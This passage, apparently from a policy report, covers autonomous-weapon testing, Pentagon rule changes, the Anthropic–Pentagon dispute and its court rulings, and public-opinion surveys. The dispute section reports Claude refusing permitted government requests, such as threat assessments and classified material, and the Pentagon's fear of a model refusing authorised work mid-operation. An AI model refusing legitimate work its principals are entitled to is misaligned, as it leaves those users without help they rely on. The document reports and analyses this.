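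Engineers have two main ways to test a weapon with fewer flights. One is simulation, since computers can run 30,000 mock attacks quickly. The failure rate in simulation applies to the real weapon only as far as the simulator resembles the world, and engineers have to check that resemblance with real flights.

The other way to reduce the number of trials needed is to combine safeguards. If the recognition software and a separate check each fail at most once in 100 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together at most once in 10,000 uses. About 300 trials of each without a failure would then roughly support a claim that otherwise needs 30,000 trials. But safeguards can fail together, as both forms of IFF and the data link did when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. Treating these failures as independent would have made the shooting seem almost impossible.

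### When the war differs from the test

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the weapon's later use. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object in 0.1% of cases in clear air but in 10% of cases in smoke. Its makers run 300 trials, six of them in smoke. The chance that the drone makes no errors in these trials is about 40% (0.999²⁹⁴ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.40), and if it makes none, the army would report a limit of 1%. In a war where 30% of attacks take place in smoke, the drone would attack the wrong object about 3% of the time.

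Testers who know that smoke matters can test it separately, but the number of trials grows quickly as they add conditions. Five kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain make 20 combinations, and limiting the failure rate to 1% in each requires 6,000 trials without a failure. Three hundred flights over one desert range in one sunny week may be closer to a handful of independent trials than to 300, because the drone will probably get the same things right on Tuesday as it did on Monday.

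Enemies are harder to test for than weather because they can study the weapon and exploit its weaknesses. For example, a certain paint pattern might defeat the drone but appear by chance on only one vehicle in 10,000. Random trials would almost certainly miss it. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, it may paint it on every vehicle in its army, raising the drone's failure rate from almost zero to nearly 100%. Random trials can't put an upper limit on the failure rate against an enemy who adapts this way, however many are run. Testers can also have a team attack the weapon, and the directive's demand for tests against adaptive adversaries seems to call for this. Such a team is very useful when it finds a weakness, but when it finds none, the enemy may still find one that the team missed.

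Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that adversaries could trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians in an allied country. The ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. A test programme that counts how often the weapon misses its target would not measure this risk.

The directive deals with unintended behaviour mainly by requiring fast repair. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct such behaviour. The requirement is sensible, but every repair produces a version with a shorter track record than the one it replaces. An army can reduce this problem by rerunning all its old tests on each new version, mostly in simulators, and by keeping new versions away from civilians until they have built up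 a track record.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version of the directive since 2023, although the deadline for updating it has passed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for tightening the existing definitions instead of starting again.

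NSPM-11 gives both sides something to quote. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and complains that earlier governments imposed too much bureaucracy. It also demands rigorous testing, and AI that people can monitor and correct. (Its clauses on companies that could restrict or disable military AI belong to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.)

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances about rights and privacy as lip service. Gallego, whose concern is weapons, asked whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had anyone assigned to prevent civilian harm. A week later, he had received no reply, according to NOTUS.

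Others welcomed the order. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* presents it as a step towards modern military institutions. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a rewrite, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He added that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. He thought Congress could do more good by passing a law that requires human judgment over the use of force. The Senate's draft defence bill in June would have partly done this by requiring human judgment in planning attacks, though it did not specify how much. It would also have written some of the directive's testing rules into law.

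Horowitz's argument is strongest for failures that hurt the army itself, since no commander wants a missile that turns back on his own troops. The people who field a weapon care less about its reliability when its mistakes harm someone else, as the launch over Zaporizhzhia showed. Although the military wanted reliable weapons, the army fielded the Patriot with poor identification friend or foe (IFF) and crews who trusted the weapon too much.

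The offices that carry out the rules have changed more than the rules themselves. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half, from 94 people to 46. This office oversees the services' testing and, under the directive, judges whether the major autonomous weapons have met the standard. Hegseth considered much of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The army, navy and air force still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, and the office exists largely to give a second opinion.

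In an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, found a similar shortage in the division that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The division had permission for ten staff but employed three, with little prospect of more, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The investigators also questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

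Ten projects are too few to describe all 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Finding risks is a good sign, since a team that had looked properly would normally find some. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because the directive requires monitoring for the weapons it covers, and monitoring is the main protection if conditions in war differ from those in testing.

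Other documents point towards faster approval and more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates an action to ones in which AI initiates it while a person monitors, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The directive already permits such systems, so the doctrine does not conflict with it. However, the doctrine is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, unless that reply was only about the present.

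On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone weapons into use faster. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had reissued it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Officials may give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. They must also treat delay as a risk, which is fair because drones can kill people at an undefended base while it waits for approval.

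The rules on reusing approvals are more doubtful. A service may repeat a safety review for the same system and use only if a material change creates a new risk, and commanders who face the same threat can rely on documents from elsewhere. A weapon that was safe at a remote desert base could face the same enemy drones beside a busy airport and mark far more friendly aircraft as targets. It could get a new safety review only if reviewers counted the airport as a material change.

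The Pentagon has also reorganised. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). An internal memo set its first deadlines in December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the target for setting up the command is October 2027 and that support in Congress looks doubtful.

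The command would seek powers to buy equipment much as the armed services do. The same organisation might then promote autonomous weapons, buy them and help judge whether they are ready. That would make the independent testing office more valuable than it was when Hegseth halved it.

### The British debate on who chooses targets

British defence officials were also considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (1 June 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. One argued that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar discussions.

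This argument is incomplete. An enemy may not care about accuracy either, but nobody suggests that British weapons should therefore be less accurate. The enemy's indifference matters only if requiring a human decision makes a weapon slower or easier to jam, so that British troops lose fights they could have won. That is plausible when defending against a swarm or, as in Ukraine, hunting vehicles under heavy jamming, but much less so when attacking a building.

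Britain's published policy is already looser than the reported requirement. Since June 2022 the Ministry of Defence has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be supervision while the weapon operates or limits that people set before launch. The ministry has also said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. That promise is easier to keep under a British definition that requires an understanding of "high-level intent".

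The published British and American positions are close. Both use flexible wording about the human role and allow the human decision to come before launch. If officials drop a stricter requirement that people choose every target, they may hardly need to change the text. Voters and allies may have taken "human involvement" to mean that somebody looks at each target, although the government never explicitly promised this.

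In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) focus more on what happens before a weapon enters service. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Without these, they warn, rapid investment, including more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, could undermine the security it is meant to provide. The Ministry of Defence's existing rules in JSP 936 call for continuous assessment, but the ministry applies them to itself.

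Britain may have found a partial remedy for tests that do not resemble war. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that gives British developers access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training military AI. Pictures of vehicles in battlefield smoke should make both the software and its tests more realistic. But the data only show how Russian forces behaved at the time, so they will become less useful as those forces change their paint, decoys and tactics, and they may be a poor guide to any other enemy.

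Cole and Wilkinson also describe worries in Westminster about "kill switches", which might let the United States disable technology that British forces depend on. Testing creates a less obvious dependence, because a British commander who receives an American weapon relies partly on American testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them to give a second opinion.

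## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled one of its own suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, a risk to national security, partly because it feared that the company could disable or alter its software during a war. This fear resembles the British worry about American kill switches. Anthropic makes Claude, the language model inside the Maven system that US forces used in Iran. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

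### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Most of the undisputed facts appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the company's two lawsuits. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

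By then the armed forces had their own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. If an officer had used the model to pick drone targets, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports, and could then have complained of a breach of contract.

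In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two restrictions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael is also one of the three officials who approve the development of new autonomous weapons. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which probably made an exception harder to negotiate.

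Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

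At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes on 3 March. The company received the notices on 4 March, and that morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

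### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because it considers today's leading models "simply not reliable enough" to power them, as Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He added that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He also wrote that partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine are vital, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but it had not accepted.

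The maker of a model has usually tested it more than anyone else and has seen failures that its customers have not. In an email in January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and where they fail. The WARBENCH results suggest he had reason to be cautious. The Claude model in that test complied with the law of war more often than any other model, but about 8% of its recommendations still violated it. At that rate, 1,000 strikes in a day would include about 80 unlawful ones, though the test scenarios were deliberately difficult and the rate would not carry over to ordinary targets.

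Amodei did not specify in his statement what error rate would be low enough, so the Pentagon could not know what would satisfy him. Unreliability might justify a warning rather than a ban when the user takes most of the risk. An engine maker, for example, tells an air force the temperature at which the engine may fail, and a pilot in trouble can exceed it, mostly risking his own life. A supplier has a better reason to refuse when an error would kill people who never agreed to the risk, as a targeting error would.

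It is also unclear whether a more reliable model would have ended the disagreement, because Anthropic had a separate objection. It told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

Anthropic feared that Claude would be too effective at surveillance. Amodei pointed out that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life, and he thought the law had not kept up with that ability. Allowing "all lawful uses" would therefore have permitted most of the surveillance that worried him.

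### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument is that Anthropic, which nobody elected, lacks the authority to set its own limits on military use. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander would need to know the terms of service of each program in a weapon as well as the law of war.

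The other argument concerns dependence on a supplier and doesn't assume bad intent. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael gave an example in a declaration, saying that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin correctly described this as an offer to allow exceptions, but a missile-defence crew with only seconds to fire would not have time to call the company.

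Claude had also refused government requests before. In 2025 it refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. According to PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, the record in the Washington case also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Those refusals result from how Anthropic trains the model, so they can happen even when the contract allows the request, and during a battle they would be as bad for the soldiers as malicious refusals.

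Testing reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because testers are most likely to have left out the unusual requests that arise in war.

However, all this applies to other companies' models too. The government conceded in the California case that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model. On WARBENCH, OpenAI's model refused more than twice as often as Claude. The military versions may behave differently, but that result doesn't suggest that changing supplier would end refusals.

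In his risk memorandum of 2 March, Michael had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Changing the model means training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a future model before delivery. Nobody can rule that out for Anthropic or any competitor, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done it or would.

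The immediate stakes were smaller than either side's language suggested. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions did not interfere with its plans in early 2026, and removing them brought no immediate benefit. The dispute was mostly about who would decide on such uses later, when the models are better and someone does want to put one in a weapon.

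### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws.

The California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise undermine it. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that she called it an "Orwellian notion" that a company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried.

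Her final ruling of 27 August reached the same conclusion on nearly every claim. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires, such as explaining why milder measures would not be enough. She also found that the government had punished the company without a hearing and in retaliation for its speech. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

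Her evidence of retaliation came largely from the government's own words. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and raised the company's clearances. In February, a senior official told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand", a remark repeated in Scientific American. That sounds like punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms, though not necessarily for talking about them.

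The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It concerned section 4713 of Title 41, part of a supply-chain law of 2018. That section covers "any person", not just an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with the words "otherwise manipulate". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (PJ Media quotes an early Bloomberg Law report that names Henderson as the author. The court record, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises it, names Katsas.)

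According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier can manipulate without a bad motive, because what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and the company admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

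Henderson replied that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should mean something similarly underhanded. A manufacturer that openly builds limits into its own product is not acting underhandedly.

| | California (Judge Lin) | Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
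| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | They mattered | Harmless, because they would not have changed the decision |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No, the cause was the refusal of contract terms |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. Congress wrote "adversary" in one and "any person" in the other, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. But the majority's definition of "manipulate" is very broad. Every software company arranges and controls the design of its product, and all the leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. The secretary could apparently use section 4713 against any of them, limited only by his own judgment of the risk.

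The courts may have disagreed about retaliation partly because they were judging different measures. The wording does not explain the disagreement, since both courts were considering the same quarrel. Lin reviewed a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which does nothing to keep Claude out of a weapon and is hard to explain except as punishment. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the Pentagon might well have ordered even if Amodei had said nothing publicly.

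The judges also differed in how much they deferred to the government. When the same panel refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military AI purchases during a war. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Lin had heard the same description and drawn the opposite conclusion, because it applies equally to every supplier.

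### After the September ruling

The Pentagon may now remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Other federal agencies may still buy it, and contractors may use it for other customers. Hegseth had announced a much broader restriction, but even before the first ruling in March, government lawyers had told Lin that the designation under section 3252 would not stop contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

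On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. Those three reversals are weak evidence for the prediction unless we also know how many such requests the court denied. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government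 was expected to appeal.

The government has continued to work with Anthropic despite blacklisting it. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

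OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract wording that OpenAI published allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This forbids much less than Anthropic's similar-sounding limit, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's clause would have bound the Pentagon regardless of Pentagon policy.

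OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud and keep its own safety software running around them. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in early March. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, and the criticism seems partly unfair. A drone whose radio link is jammed cannot use a model in a data centre, so the cloud restriction may keep OpenAI's models out of some autonomous weapons more effectively than the contract wording does.

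The safety layer also complicates the Pentagon's argument. If it works as OpenAI described, OpenAI has software running between the soldier and the model, whereas Anthropic no longer had access to its model after handing it over. The Pentagon may therefore have replaced a supplier that could not interrupt an operation with one that can.

Google once had a stricter rule than either. After its employees forced it out of Project Maven in 2018, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as its first model, and Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in new contracts with every contractor, including Google.

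Google could drop its pledge on its own because it had made it to the public, not to a customer. A restriction in a contract is harder to drop, since both parties must agree to change it, but it also gives the customer a reason to choose another supplier. Because several companies can supply a similar model, a single refusal probably affects which model the Pentagon uses more than what the Pentagon does. Some OpenAI and Google employees evidently did not want that outcome, since they filed a brief supporting Anthropic that neither employer joined.

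### The maker's trust and the customer's

Mayer and his co-authors' three qualities help to separate the two sides' doubts. Hegseth praised Claude's ability to Amodei in person, while Anthropic doubted its own product's ability, at least in a weapon. This reverses the usual worry that suppliers will exaggerate what their products can do because they have a commercial interest in doing so. A buyer should normally take such a warning seriously, because it costs the seller money.

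The Pentagon doubted Anthropic's integrity, which in that model means keeping to principles that the trusting party accepts. Anthropic was predictable, since it had stated its two limits openly and kept to them for two years. But the Pentagon did not accept the principle behind them, and from its point of view a supplier that sticks firmly to the wrong principles is worse than a flexible one. The appeals court could therefore rule against Anthropic while saying that it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

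Anthropic also had doubts about the Pentagon. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" meant trusting that the law was adequate and that the Pentagon would interpret it honestly. Michael asked the company for more or less that trust in one email. In his public statement, Amodei did not accuse the Pentagon of planning anything illegal. He also said the company had never objected to a particular operation. But an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in one. Neither side could see what the other was doing, and the question damaged trust because the Pentagon took it as a sign of disapproval. Before the blacklisting, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

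Lin thought the Pentagon's conduct was inconsistent with real distrust. It kept Claude for up to six more months, negotiated on the day the notices arrived and later took an interest in Mythos. Keeping Claude is weaker evidence than it looks, because an army in the middle of a war may rely on software from a company it distrusts if it has no replacement. The email of 4 March is much harder to reconcile with distrust, because a new contract clause would not have protected the Pentagon from a potential saboteur.

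The Pentagon did not need to trust its supplier as much as its lawyers claimed. It can keep a fixed copy of a model, test it, refuse updates until it has tested them too, and have another company's model ready. It can do all this without judging Amodei's character. Anthropic had no equivalent protection. It could not monitor how the Pentagon used Claude or switch the model off, so its ban on autonomous weapons would have worked only if the Pentagon chose to obey it.

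## What surveys show about public opinion

The public knows even less than Anthropic did about how a government uses AI in war, and has no contract with the government to enforce. People can still object, and campaigners have long cited polls in which most people do. Most of those polls were only about weapons that kill on their own.

### Six uses of AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The polling company Ipsos collected the answers online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, mostly before the war with Iran began.

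The averages below are plain averages of the nine national means.

| Use of AI | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | China, 5.50 | Finland, 5.04 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | 5.15 | China, 5.47 | Britain, 4.94 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | China, 5.52 | Britain, 4.71 |
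| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | China, 5.41 | Britain, 4.67 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.92 | China, 5.40 | Britain, 4.45 |
| A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | Taiwan, 5.06 | Britain, 3.89 |

Across all six uses, respondents in China were the most favourable (5.39) and those in Britain the least (4.61). The autonomous weapon was the lowest-rated use in every country, but its rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain. Jungherr and colleagues describe a sharp drop in support when nobody oversees lethal force, but ratings fell by an average of 0.42 points from suggesting attacks to carrying them out, which seems fairly modest on a seven-point scale.

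Americans also disagreed widely about the autonomous weapon. Their ratings averaged 4.31, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.97. Picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random would have given a standard deviation of 2. The American public is therefore divided about such weapons rather than mildly in favour of them.

Survey respondents were nearly as comfortable with software that identifies targets for air strikes as with drones that disrupt communications. Lavender and Maven are used for roughly this kind of target identification. Most respondents seem to care whether a person makes the final decision, but a person also approved the strikes in Gaza and the strike on the school in Minab.

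The share of respondents who answered "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who rated none of the six uses tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy on principle, so the averages are probably a little too favourable. Comparisons between countries are approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently, and some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their army. Nationality matters less than the table suggests, since only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries and the rest was between people in the same country.

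### Which attitudes go with support

Jungherr and colleagues combined the six ratings into one support score and used a regression to estimate how the score changes with each attitude when the others stay the same. The best predictor was the belief that AI benefits society, for example through economic growth. Support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of agreement with that belief, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force.

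Moral objection to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the combined score. People whose objection was one standard deviation stronger did rate the autonomous weapon lower, but by only 0.17 points.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who worry more about AI, whether about unemployment or about a threat to humanity, supported its military use slightly more, by 0.10 points for each extra point of worry. The researchers had predicted that these people would support it less.

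The researchers suggest that worried people may think AI is powerful and not want their country to be without it if an enemy has it. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive, which fits this explanation. The researchers also suggest that a high risk rating may simply mean that someone thinks AI is important.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Agreeing with any of the risk statements raised a respondent's risk score, so this habit would inflate that score, and a habit of choosing high numbers would inflate the support score as well. The researchers had also expected people with more confidence in international rules to show less support, but they too showed more, by 0.10 points. Ipsos removed respondents who answered too quickly or gave the same answer to every question in a grid,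 but that catches only the extreme cases. If this explanation is right, moral objection may matter more than the regression suggests, because the same habit would have hidden part of its effect.

### When the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested what would change people's minds, which a survey at one moment cannot show. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack with one of two drones. A remote pilot chose the target for one drone, and software chose it for the other. Participants chose which drone to use.

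The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Among participants who read nothing about this risk, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The other shares in the table are approximate and based on the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report.

| What participants read about the risk | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
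| It was the same for both drones | about 13% |
| It was somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| It was much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

The odds of a choice are the share who make it divided by the share who don't, so 7% means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. Reading that the risks were equal doubled the odds to about 0.15, or 13%. Reading that the piloted drone was somewhat riskier multiplied them by a further 10.24, to about 1.55, or 61%. The increase from 13% to 61% is far too large to be chance, but the final increase, from 61% to 66%, could be. The increase from 7% to 13% is also uncertain, because it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the American population.

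Most participants therefore objected to the autonomous drone only while they thought it was no safer than the piloted one. People also start out assuming that it is riskier. In a separate survey, 300 Americans estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Even those who thought the risks were about equal usually preferred the piloted one.

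The 7% doesn't mean that 93% of Americans would forbid the weapon. When participants had no information about risk, the autonomous drone had no stated advantage, so they gave up nothing by rejecting it. Also, participants who wanted neither drone eventually had to pick one.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* builds on a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, who found that Americans were less opposed to an autonomous weapon when it had a military advantage over the alternatives, such as protecting American troops. In the Nigerian scenario, both drones kept the troops out of danger, so troop protection could not explain the switch. The two experiments suggest that many people will accept an autonomous weapon if it saves the lives of soldiers or civilians.

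The experiment gave participants a comparison of error rates that they could take as fact, which the real public does not have. The Pentagon has published no such comparison for an autonomous weapon, and in the closest public figures, the older ones for Maven, human analysts did better. If an army claimed that its drone was safer than a pilot, people would probably doubt it more than participants doubted the researchers. Some of that doubt would be justified, because rare errors are hard to measure.

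### Accountability and dignity

Rosendorf and colleagues also tested whether people worry that nobody will be held responsible for a machine's mistakes, an everyday version of Sparrow's argument. One group read that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This group was not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone than the group that read only that the risks were equal.

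In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought, when asked, that it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. But that belief did not predict which drone they preferred, and only 8 of 216 people in the group that read nothing about risk mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Perhaps a promise that officers will be held responsible for deaths is not very convincing either.

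The third concern was dignity. Some philosophers argue that a machine degrades its victims because it treats them as data and cannot understand what killing means. A month after the experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the same participants how strongly they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity, that only humans should kill humans, and that an automated execution device would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Those who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link was not significant in the groups that had read that the autonomous drone was safer.

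This is limited evidence that dignity matters, as the researchers acknowledge. The statement that only humans should kill humans is also very close to a rejection of the autonomous drone, so some link between them was almost inevitable. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, though 41% thought death by computer program less ethical.

No participant used the word "dignity" when explaining their choice, but one wrote, "Humans have compassion, computers don't." That is close to the philosophers' point about understanding what killing means. The public may share part of the concern without thinking of it in terms of dignity.

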